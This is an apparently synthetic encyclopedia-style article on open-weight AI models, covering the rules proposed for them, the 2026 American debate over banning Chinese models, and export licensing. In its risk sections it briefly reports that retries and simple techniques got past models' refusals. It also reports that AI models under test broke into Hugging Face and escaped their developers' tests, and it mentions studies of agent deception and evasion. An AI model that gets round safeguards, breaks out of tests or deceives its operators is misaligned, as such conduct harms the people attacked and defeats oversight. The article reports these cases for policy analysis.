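# International bans and testing regimes for open-weight AI models, and the objections to restricting publication

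## What it means to publish model weights, and what a rule can forbid or require

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with a short program they are enough to run it. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish the weights of many of their models, and Meta, Google and OpenAI have published the weights of some of theirs. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers use it through a paid or free service. Since 2023, legislators, companies and campaigners have proposed banning the publication of weights for the most capable models, licensing it, or allowing it only after tests and safeguards. Opponents argue that publication is a form of expression, that its benefits outweigh its dangers, and that no government can stop the spread of a file that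 anyone can copy.

### What the file contains, and how big it is

A language model runs on a program that turns text into numbers, combines them with the model's weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of a word. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust each weight slightly to improve the predictions, which accounts for most of the expense. The program that runs the finished model is short and contains little that is secret, so anyone who has the weights effectively has the model.

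The file is smaller than one might expect. A model with one trillion weights (the field also calls them parameters), at four bits each, takes up

10¹² × 4 bits = 4 × 10¹² bits = 5 × 10¹¹ bytes = 500 gigabytes.

A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter. That fits on a single consumer drive, and a gigabit internet connection can transfer it in a little over an hour. At sixteen bits, a common format in training, the same model would take up two terabytes, but rounding to four bits loses some accuracy. Amazon Ergo, a real model of similar size, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks it as the strongest American open-weight model of December 2026.

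Running such a model requires holding its weights in fast memory, not just on a drive. Half a terabyte of fast memory means a server, bought or rented, rather than a laptop. But the hardware needed for a given level of performance shrinks over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the research institute's running list of findings, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

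### Open weights, open source and the degrees between

Open-source AI, in the strict sense, means a model that comes with its weights, its code and enough information about its data for someone to rebuild it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, adopted a definition along these lines in 2024. People often call any downloadable model "open source", but many well-known open-weight models don't meet this definition. A programmer who has a program's source code can read it, fix faults and rebuild the program, but nobody can read a trillion weights that way. To rebuild a model, an outsider would need the training data, the training code and enough computing power, and developers who publish weights often keep the data to themselves.

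In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) reject the division of AI systems into open and closed. They divide an AI system into seven components: computing hardware, data, source code, weights, system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model), operational control and records, and the people who do the work. A developer can open each of these to a greater or lesser degree. They argue that American policy, including the government's 2024 report on open weights and its 2025 AI Action Plan, has focused too narrowly on the weights. That seems right for some of the benefits of openness, since holding a developer to account for what went into a model depends more on the data than on the weights. The narrow focus is more justified for the dangers, because the weights are the only one of the seven components that gives a stranger a working capability.

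Open-weight models also differ in what their licences allow. Epoch AI sorts the open-weight models in its database into those with unrestricted use, restricted use and non-commercial use only. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, describes custom terms that cap the volume of use, require attribution, or forbid training a competing model on the outputs. Such terms work on companies with lawyers and something to lose, but do little to stop anonymous users who never meant to comply.

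Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own machines, without an account or outside monitoring. They can fine-tune it by training it further on a small set of examples to change its behaviour or skills, and pass the result on as a derivative model. They can study the numbers inside it as it runs. They can also keep the same version for as long as they like, whereas the customer of a closed model sends questions and gets answers only for as long as the developer offers the service.

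### Why nobody can take a release back

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can keep copying and sharing them without using the developer's servers, even if the developer deletes the download page. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, explains what the developer gives up. With a closed model, the company can watch for misuse, screen questions and answers with separate programs, ban users, fix weaknesses once someone finds them and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. All of these measures depend on control over access, which the developer permanently loses by releasing the weights.

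The remaining safeguard is the model's own training to refuse harmful requests, which people with access to the weights can often reverse by fine-tuning. AISI's testers didn't need to fine-tune DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. It occasionally declined a task, but they got past the refusal by trying again a few times. Researchers are working on safeguards that would survive further training, but AISI says no current approach guarantees safety.

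Publishing weights is not completely irreversible, because a law passed after release can still bind the companies that host them, rent out servers or build products on the model, and most of these companies would obey. But it would not stop a criminal who already has a copy. Acting late therefore removes much of the model's benefit but relatively little of its danger, which is the main reason so many proposals focus on the moment before publication.

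Meta's experience in 2023 shows how easily copies of model weights spread. In February the company announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating. By mid-March a programmer, Georgi Gerganov, had written software that ran the smallest model on a laptop, with its weights stored at four bits each and taking up roughly 3.5 gigabytes. By then a group at Stanford University had also spent less than 600 dollars fine-tuning the same model to follow instructions. In July Meta published the successor, Llama 2, for general download under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

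LLaMA's weights became public through a leak, without Meta deciding to publish them. A rule against publication therefore needs to be paired with a rule about securing the weights, or it binds only the developers who would have asked permission anyway. We can learn much less from the leak about the danger of public weights, because LLaMA was a weak model by the standards of just a year later.

### How far open models trail closed ones

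After a closed model becomes able to do something dangerous, some time passes before anyone can download a model that does the same. AISI treats this interval as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed systems can fix the weaknesses those systems would let an attacker exploit. The length of the interval also determines how quickly lawmakers need to act.

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best models in the world by four months on average from January to May 2026. It compared them using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score. For each day, the researchers took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not yet significantly ahead of it. If the open-weight model must instead have the higher score,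 the gap grows to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The British figure from July covers only cyber capabilities. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering and web exploitation, at levels from technically minded novice to expert. It also used simulated networks in which a model must complete an attack by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, performed like closed models released four months earlier. On the networks, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. The gap is therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models from January to September 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence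 because it rests on fewer tests, and the simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Later measurements disagree. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on a cyber version of Epoch's index. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology put the same model only about four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. On general ability, Raschka found on 3 December 2026 that the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier; for Amazon Ergo the lag was 177 days. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* mentions a projected lag of nine months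 for Chinese models, based on tighter American chip controls and closed developers' better defences against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Raschka's figures do not yet support that projection.

General measures may flatter open models. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and that closed laboratories do not always release their most capable systems. *How far behind are open models* compares the two kinds of benchmark and suggests that public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, although some of the difference may arise because outside hosting companies run open models badly. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, raises a different objection, which is that testers use simple, uniform set-ups for coding tasks, while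 models train with richer tools.

The evidence probably doesn't support an estimate more precise than three to seven months for how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Even a steady lag shouldn't reassure someone who worries about how capable the most advanced models have become. If closed models gain a dangerous capability in March, a six-month lag means that anyone can use it by September.

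### Benefits, dangers and marginal risk

Open models can cost less to run. At advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost Britain's AISI about 85 dollars with Anthropic's closed Opus models, an estimated 46 with GLM-5.2 and 1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model also got less far. Privacy matters more to some users. A company that runs a model on its own machines sends no confidential data to a supplier, and Nobel and colleagues cite work at a Boston hospital in which Meta's open Llama 3.1 performed on a par with leading closed models at listing possible diagnoses for complex cases. Cooley adds that the user must then secure and monitor the system, and may have no supplier to indemnify it when something goes wrong. Researchers also benefit, because some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires the weights themselves.

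Open weights also give users independence, because no supplier can alter or retire a model they already hold. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* argues that this matters to states and firms outside the United States. American companies limit their most cyber-capable models to a few hundred approved organisations, it says, so open models may be the only realistic basis for defence in the near term for nearly everyone else. The title refers to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models under internal test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, concludes that systems which stop one attack can stop millions. Papadatos, who heads the safety organisation SaferAI,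 thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

Cyberattack is the danger with the most public evidence. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past that model's safeguards in between 64 and 100 per cent of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and has an interest in the conclusion, though they also acknowledge that defenders can use the same capabilities. Others have reported similar findings. According to The Straits Times, the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the model had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working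 attacks for roughly 1,000 dollars each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users as an update.

One fear is that a model with expert knowledge of biology or chemistry could help someone who lacks it to make weapons. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, opposes a ban but accepts that users can often easily remove the guardrails against this. Another fear is loss of control, in which an AI system comes to act against its operators and nobody can stop it. If its weights are open, nobody can turn off every copy. So far, though, the evidence does not show that loss of control is a problem specific to open models. According to The Straits Times, Reuters counted at least 20 studies and evaluations of deception, concealed failure or evasion by agents that ran on Chinese models, but found no sign that any agent had escaped its operators' control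 by itself. American companies with closed models, meanwhile, have had incidents of runaway agents.

A particular release is usually judged by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what existing models and public information already allow. If a model explains how to culture a bacterium and a library textbook explains it equally well, the marginal risk is near zero, however alarming the model's answer looks. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues made this idea central to their 2024 paper on open foundation models. For each claimed danger, they considered what people could already do without such models and how well existing defences would cope.

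It is hard to judge how much an open-weight release adds, because the answer depends on the model it is compared with. GLM-5.3 gave outsiders a great deal that they did not have if the baseline is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a closed model that only approved organisations could use. It added less to the open-weight models released shortly before it, such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks in a joint British and American test reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A regulator who always compares with the last open release may approve many small steps that add up to a large one. The availability of other models also weakens the case for a national ban on publication, which prevents very little once an equally capable model is available from another country.

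### Five kinds of rule

The proposals and laws differ in whether a test can change the outcome. A release ban covers a class of models, which a statute might define by the computing power used in training, and a good test result does not exempt a model. A testing duty requires the developer to have evaluators try to get dangerous help from the model before release, and may make publication depend on the results. A mitigation duty sets a level of risk and leaves the developer some choice in how to meet it, although an open-weight developer has fewer options because it cannot monitor use or ban individual users once the weights are published.

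Export licences and bans on use come from trade and security law, and they don't fit open weights well. A ban on use comes after the file is already public. An export licence assumes a sender and a destination, but a public download page serves every country at once, so the law has to specify whether posting a file counts as exporting it.

| Kind of rule | Whom it binds | At what moment | What happens to a model that fails |
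|---|---|---|---|
| Release ban | The developer, and anyone else who holds the weights | Before publication | There is no test to pass; every model in the class stays unpublished |
| Ban on use | Users, public agencies or hosting companies in the country | After publication, when someone buys, hosts or runs the model | They must stop using it; copies elsewhere remain |
| Export licence | Whoever sends the weights abroad or to a foreign person | Before the transfer | The government refuses the licence; use at home may continue |
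| Testing duty | The developer | Before release | If the regulator can stop the release, the weights stay private; if not, the developer reports the result and may publish |
| Mitigation duty | The developer | Before release, and afterwards as far as the developer still has control | The developer must lower the risk or hold the model back, and may face a penalty if it does neither |

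## The American dispute over banning Chinese open-weight models in 2026

In July 2026, Trump administration officials discussed ways to keep American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. By early December, they had not banned any of these models from ordinary commercial use. Supporters and opponents of a ban disagreed about what a government can do about a model whose weights a foreign company has already released for free, and about whether a ban would hurt attackers or mainly the people who defend against them.

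### American policy before July 2026

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published a report on open-weight models that President Biden had ordered the previous year. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to gather evidence on marginal risk, set thresholds for action, and keep the option of restricting particular models later. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open models more strongly. It left developers to choose between open and closed release, promoted American open models to spread American technology abroad, and asked the Commerce Department to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

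Senator Josh Hawley had already introduced a much harsher bill in January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. The bill, which has not become law, would prohibit importing AI technology or intellectual property developed in China and exporting American AI technology to China. It took its penalties from export control law, which allows up to 20 years in prison. Critics pointed out that anyone who downloads a Chinese model arguably imports Chinese technology, so the bill threatened students and hobbyists as well as companies. The word "import" is also hard to apply to downloads. If an American platform already holds a copy of DeepSeek's weights and a user in Ohio downloads it from a server in Virginia, it's unclear which of them imported it, or when.

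By the summer of 2026, officials were worried about ordinary businesses using Chinese models. On 8 July, Cooper (2026) reported in *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* that American companies were turning to these models to cut costs and that the government wanted to restrict the practice. The release that turned the issue into a public dispute came about a week later.

### Kimi K3 and the plans for a ban

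Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July and said it rivalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The news rattled investors, as Shepard reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026), and policymakers in Washington raised the possibility of a crackdown. On 20 July, Axios reported that K3 had revived earlier attempts inside the administration to impose de facto bans on foreign open models.

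Most of the measures under discussion stopped short of a ban. ChinaTechNews's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists the options reported by Axios: regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing, and official cybersecurity warnings that would deter companies from using the models. In 2025 the Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply with controlled goods or technology without a licence. The reaction in China was scornful. Zhang's *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times, cites experts who thought that restrictions would expose American weaknesses without halting Chinese progress.

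Within days the plan had narrowed. The New York Times reported that the White House preferred bans on specific models to a blanket ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. A list of named models lets officials tie each entry to evidence about what that model can do, but it goes out of date quickly. Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro by early December, so a ban on "Kimi K3" drafted in July would have missed the company's best model within five months unless it also covered successors.

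Supporters of a ban wanted to prevent a crippling cyberattack and preserve the American lead in AI, as Forlini explains in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). The security case against K3 was thin because the model trailed the leading Western models by a wide margin on cybersecurity benchmarks, according to The Decoder, which adds that the concern could prove valid in time. The concern gained support when GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released later, produced working attacks on Firefox.

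### Distillation and the threat of sanctions

The administration also objected to how Chinese developers built their models. In a memo of 23 April, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign organisations, based mainly in China, of distilling leading American systems on an industrial scale (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies 'Exploiting' AI Models*, 2026). In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). He said the government would first have to find a company guilty of stealing intellectual property by distillation (NDTV, *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, carrying a Reuters report from November).

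Members of Congress drafted several similar bills. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Huizenga's proposal would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that copy American models through improper queries, and consider putting them on the Commerce Department's blacklist or imposing sanctions under a 1977 emergency-powers law. H.R. 8283 would add a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List", according to FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which endorses the bill. The bill's text on govinfo treats training on another model's outputs as legitimate when it complies with the owner's terms. In August, Senator Bill Hagerty introduced the BLADE Act, which would also require the executive branch to identify the foreign entities responsible, according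 to Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026).

The public evidence of unauthorised distillation comes mostly from the companies that say they are its victims. In September Anthropic said it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Z.ai (Zhipu), and OpenAI linked part of an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning to people associated with Moonshot. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports both claims and Moonshot's denial, in which the company said that K3 had improved because of changes to its architecture. Anthropic and OpenAI hold the account records and compete with the firms they accuse, so outsiders can't easily check how much of K3's ability came from copying. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that distillation matters most for post-training, the later stage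 in which developers refine a model's performance on particular tasks. A developer that lost access to American models' outputs would therefore still have its base model.

Even if the distillation charge is true, it supports a narrower remedy than a ban on open weights. The charge concerns the developer's conduct, so it would also justify a penalty for a closed Chinese model trained in the same way, but not action against an equally dangerous open model built honestly. Sanctions on Moonshot would also not remove K3's weights from the machines that already hold them.

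Companies can act against distillation without waiting for a law. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic reported in October that new defences had cut the reasoning text outsiders could extract from its models by 90 to 99 per cent, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. Zhou adds that David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, suggested such defences could make immediate government intervention less necessary.

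### The letter of 24 July

On 24 July a group of technology companies published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Microsoft organised it and that 235 companies had signed by early August, including Nvidia, Amazon and the Linux Foundation. Meta and Palantir were among the early signatories, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined later. The signatories wrote about open-weight models in general, without mentioning China or Moonshot. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) reports that they asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" that would weaken competition and push more users towards Chinese systems.

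The competition argument is strong against restrictions on American open models, because customers who want a downloadable model would then have to take a Chinese one. It is much weaker against a ban on Chinese models alone, which would remove the foreign competitor and leave the American models in place. To oppose that ban, the signatories need an argument about price. Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, told Forlini that Chinese models apply "some price pressure" in a field where every company is spending heavily.

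On security, the letter's signatories argue that closed models can fail or be breached in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that dependence on a few suppliers means a failure at one of them affects everyone. They argue that open models let many researchers examine a system's behaviour and develop safeguards. The first claim is hard to dispute after a summer in which closed models broke out of their own developers' tests. But it supports having some open models, and is little help in deciding whether a particular model's weights are too dangerous to publish. The signatories also defend distillation as a widely used technique and warn against confusing it with misappropriation, which puts them at odds with both Kratsios and Anthropic.

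Forlini doubts that the signatories acted on principle. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and can expect more customers as those models spread, while its biggest buyers among the closed laboratories are designing their own chips. Replit builds on other companies' models and saves money when they are cheap. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's interest is less obvious, since cheap Chinese models undercut it, but Forlini suggests that it fears a government that decides which models a company may offer. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed. These interests are a reason to check the signatories' claims against other evidence, but they don't show that the claims are false.

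### Whether open weights help defenders or attackers

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that such a ban would be protectionist and ineffective. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against distillation, and stronger safety tests for all models, open and closed. His reply is consistent with the reported lobbying if Anthropic sought curbs on chips and distillation, but not if it sought a ban on the models.

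Amodei also rejected the letter's claim about defenders, denying that broad access to capabilities "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers". He thought the opposite at least as likely. The signatories' argument resembles the usual case for open-source software, that anyone can find a flaw and every user benefits when someone repairs it. This applies only partly to weights, because a researcher who finds a way around an open model's safeguards can publish a version with stronger ones, but an attacker has no reason to install it and can keep using the weaker version indefinitely.

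Still, defenders sometimes need a model they control themselves. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after hosted models had refused the work. An investigator must feed the attacker's code and commands to the model, and a hosted service's filter may not be able to tell the investigator from the attacker. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so it didn't need a supplier's permission. The case is good evidence that an open model can matter in an emergency, though it is only one case, and a comparable American model would have done as well. Closed suppliers could also approve incident investigators in advance, which would help large organisations more than a small company that has never needed such access before.

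Amodei's doubt is stronger for biology than for software, and he names biological attacks among the misuses he fears. A defender who finds a software flaw can send a repair to millions of machines within days. A model might help design a vaccine just as quickly, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it into patients, and an attacker doesn't have to wait for any of this. But an attacker must obtain materials and make a pathogen work in a laboratory, which a text model can explain but not do. How much open weights favour attackers in biology therefore depends on whether a lack of knowledge or a lack of laboratory skill stops most of them. The letter and the published parts of the exchange that followed did not settle that question, and evidence about cyberattacks can't settle it either.

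### What the government had decided by December 2026

The clearest prohibitions predate Kimi K3 and apply to government use. Section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, or companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* notes that the Secretary of Defense may grant waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that the ban extends to the tools contractors use. The act's Section 6604 keeps DeepSeek off the intelligence agencies' systems, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6604*.

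After July, pressure for wider limits came mainly from Congress. Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 29 July asking for broader restrictions on contractors, according to Prokerala's *US senator warns against Chinese AI models*. On 1 October two representatives introduced H.R. 10670, the China FIREWALL Act, which would forbid federal agencies to use or buy Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would bar the Pentagon from using models from ten named Chinese developers, including Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu. In November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report after a seven-month investigation of American companies. They recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers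 urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. None of these proposals had become law by early December. Congressional leaders had still not released the final defence bill, as Eastland notes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

The executive branch did even less about the models themselves. As of mid-November it had neither restricted nor punished the Chinese companies, according to NDTV. The voluntary testing framework that the White House showed to AI companies on 4 August left out American open-weight models, as Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports. The Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a milder measure that would make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, would have to post such a notice. Officials hoped that embarrassment would discourage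 use without a new restriction that angered industry or Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether the plan was gaining support.

### Who could be made to obey a ban

A ban could forbid publishing, hosting or downloading a Chinese model, or using it in business or in government. These prohibitions apply to different people, and an investigator would need different evidence for each.

Publishing is the easiest act to prove, because Moonshot puts its weights on a public page under its own name, on a known date. But the company is in Beijing, and an American court has no practical way to make it keep its next model private. The US government can threaten to cut off its access to American customers, investors and technology, which might influence a company that depends on them but would have no effect on one that had already lost all three.

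Officials have more leverage over hosting, because many of the hosts are American. Some offer the file for download, and others run the model and charge for answers. Both kinds advertise publicly, so officials could often find a breach by reading a catalogue. A platform that has to remove K3 can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and block every upload that matches, but this catches only exact copies. If a user rounds the weights to four bits, the new file has a different hash, though the model keeps most of its abilities. The platform would then have to compare the weights directly or trust the uploader's description.

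A ban on downloading applies to anyone with an internet connection. An American platform may have logs of which accounts downloaded a model, but the government would have no such record for anyone who copied it from a foreign site or a colleague's drive. The government would have to search private machines to find those copies. Prosecutors could charge a few people to deter others, probably those who had carelessly discussed their copies in public.

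Businesses that use a model leave far more evidence. They have engineers who know what runs on the servers, invoices for computing, contracts with customers, and former employees with grievances. Some announce which models they use. Anysphere built its Composer 2 coding model on a version of Kimi, and a co-founder of the delivery company DoorDash said that it routes some internal tasks through Kimi. The House investigators nevertheless found it difficult to track how widely Chinese models are used in the economy, according to Yeni Şafak. A disclosure rule would help, since a company that lied on its website would commit an offence easier to prove than the use itself.

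A ban on government use is the easiest of the five to enforce. Agencies control their own networks and can refuse to pay a supplier until it certifies which models its product contains. Even so, officials can fail to notice a model inside a product they run. Reuters reported in September that a government website had used an Alibaba model to let people search proposed federal regulations.

### A fine-tuned model that moves to Europe

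Suppose a start-up in Ohio downloads Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 and stores it on its own servers, and the government bans the model the following January. If the ban covers only publishing, hosting and downloading, the start-up has not violated it, because it downloaded the model beforehand. Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would also change little, because the list restricts what Americans send to a company and the start-up sends nothing to Moonshot.

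In February the start-up fine-tunes K3 on insurance claims. A ban on commercial use would cover this step if it counted modification as use and made no exception for copies companies already had. Investigators could prove a breach from the training logs, but they would first need a reason to look, because nobody outside the company can see what happens on its servers.

The start-up names the result ClaimWriter. A ban that mentions only Kimi K3 leaves room to argue that ClaimWriter is a different model. Section 1651 of the Senate's draft defence bill is meant to close that gap for the Pentagon. As Zhou describes it, a derivative model is one whose weights, parameters or training outputs derive substantially from a restricted system, whether by fine-tuning, distillation, merging or quantisation (rounding weights to fewer bits). ClaimWriter clearly meets this definition. It is less clear whether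 the definition covers a model that averages one part K3 with nine parts of an American model, or one that learned from a few thousand K3 answers, because that depends on how officials interpret "substantially".

The start-up now sends ClaimWriter to a firm in Lyon, which offers it to customers as an online service. An American ban on using K3 does not by itself forbid the transfer, which is a matter for export law. The ban also does not bind the French firm, which operates under French and European law. The start-up could even supply ClaimWriter without sending K3's own weights. A common method of fine-tuning leaves the original model unchanged and produces a small additional file, called an adapter, often less than 1 per cent of the model's size. The firm in Lyon could download K3 and add the adapter.

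American law applies again when Americans buy the service. A hospital in Ohio that pays for ClaimWriter is using a derivative of K3, and a ban on commercial use could cover the hospital if the law defined derivatives to include ClaimWriter. The hospital may know only the product's name, though, so lawmakers would have to decide whether to punish people who did not know and how far a customer must investigate. A federal contractor would have less excuse for not knowing, because H.R. 10670 would keep software built on a restricted model out of federal purchases. The contractor would have to ask the French firm what ClaimWriter is made from, and the firm would lose the sale if it did not answer honestly.

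### What an enforceable ban would achieve

The most common practical objection, which appears in the headline of Uko's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (2026), is that an outright American ban would be nearly impossible to enforce because anyone can download the weights. If the aim is to remove every copy, the objection is right, for the same reason that a developer cannot take back a release.

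The objection is much weaker against a rule that aims to make lawful commercial use expensive. Airbnb has shareholders, auditors and lawyers, and wouldn't conceal a banned model to save money on customer service. Most large companies would stop using banned models within months, and most start-ups that hoped to sell to them would follow. Zhou expects that, even without a ban, firms that serve federal agencies or regulated industries may rely less on Chinese models because procurement rules are getting stricter.

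A ban on commercial use can be enforced well enough to be useful, but mostly against people who were not going to attack anyone. If the government fears that American companies will come to depend on Chinese suppliers, or that a model in a power company's control room has hidden faults, a ban can help because the companies that obey are the ones it needs to influence. Limiting use in government and critical infrastructure would address the second fear with much less harm than a general ban. A ban is poorly suited to preventing a crippling cyberattack, because it would deprive an organisation like Hugging Face of a tool in an emergency and leave its attackers with the same tool. It might slow some unskilled attackers, who would have to rent a large server or find a foreign host instead of using an American service, but that gain is modest compared with the loss to every lawful user.

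To reduce the danger itself, a government has to act before the weights are public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work if they apply at the right chokepoints. The Commerce Department targeted one chokepoint with a rule that took effect on 19 November and covers certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Some operators that already provide such services must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. VOA relays early estimates from unnamed sources that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, due in November, could slip into 2027, and that the gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if the company lost all its overseas computing. Chinese developers may replace some of the lost computing power with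 Huawei's chips. The rule does not ban anyone from publishing, downloading or using a model, but it may delay the next Chinese open-weight releases more than any of the bans that Washington discussed in July.

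## Export licences for model weights in the United States and China

Export law applies before a transfer, so it could in principle block the release of a dangerous model while the developer still controls every copy. But American rules exempt information that anyone can obtain, and China's draft rules of October 2026 would give developers near-automatic permission to publish. Both sets of rules are stricter about sending weights privately to one foreign company than about publishing them for everyone.

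### How an export licence works

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Each entry has a control number, which exporters use to check whether they need a licence for the destination and whether an exception applies. They must also check who will receive the item and why, because even an unlisted item can need a licence if it is going to a weapons programme. The licence application names the recipient and the purpose, and officials grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions.

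If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign person in its own office, American law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. If the Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence to send the weights of a laboratory's best model to India, an Indian engineer on a work visa couldn't open the file in San Francisco without a licence either. A colleague with a green card could, because the rules don't count permanent residents as foreign persons. AI laboratories employ many researchers from abroad, so a strict control on weights would affect their own staff before it affected any customer.

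### Why published weights need no licence

American export rules stop covering technology and most software once someone has published it, which means making it available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting it on a website anyone can visit is enough. One reason is that a licence can't keep a foreign government from reading what is already in a library. Another is the constitutional protection of speech, which programmers invoked in the 1990s when the government tried to require export licences for their encryption software.

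The exemption can make it easier to publish a model's weights to everyone than to share them with one foreign partner. If BIS has listed the weights, a developer that wants a partner in Singapore to run them must apply for a licence, which BIS may refuse. The developer needs no licence to post the same file on a public page, where the partner and anyone else can download it.

Some open-weight releases may not qualify for the exemption for published material. Meta's first LLaMA was probably not legally published, because the company chose who received the weights. A release probably does count as published if anyone can download the weights and the licence lets users pass them on, even if it restricts some uses.

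Many other countries have a similar exemption because of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 states on which arms and dual-use goods to control. Its members include the United States, Russia, India and most of Europe, but not China. The arrangement is not a treaty, and each member applies the common list through its own law. The list's controls on technology and software don't apply to anything "in the public domain", which members define as available without restrictions on further dissemination. That wording leaves room to argue that information about to be published is not yet in the public domain, as the Dutch government did when it required a licence for a virology paper in 2012.

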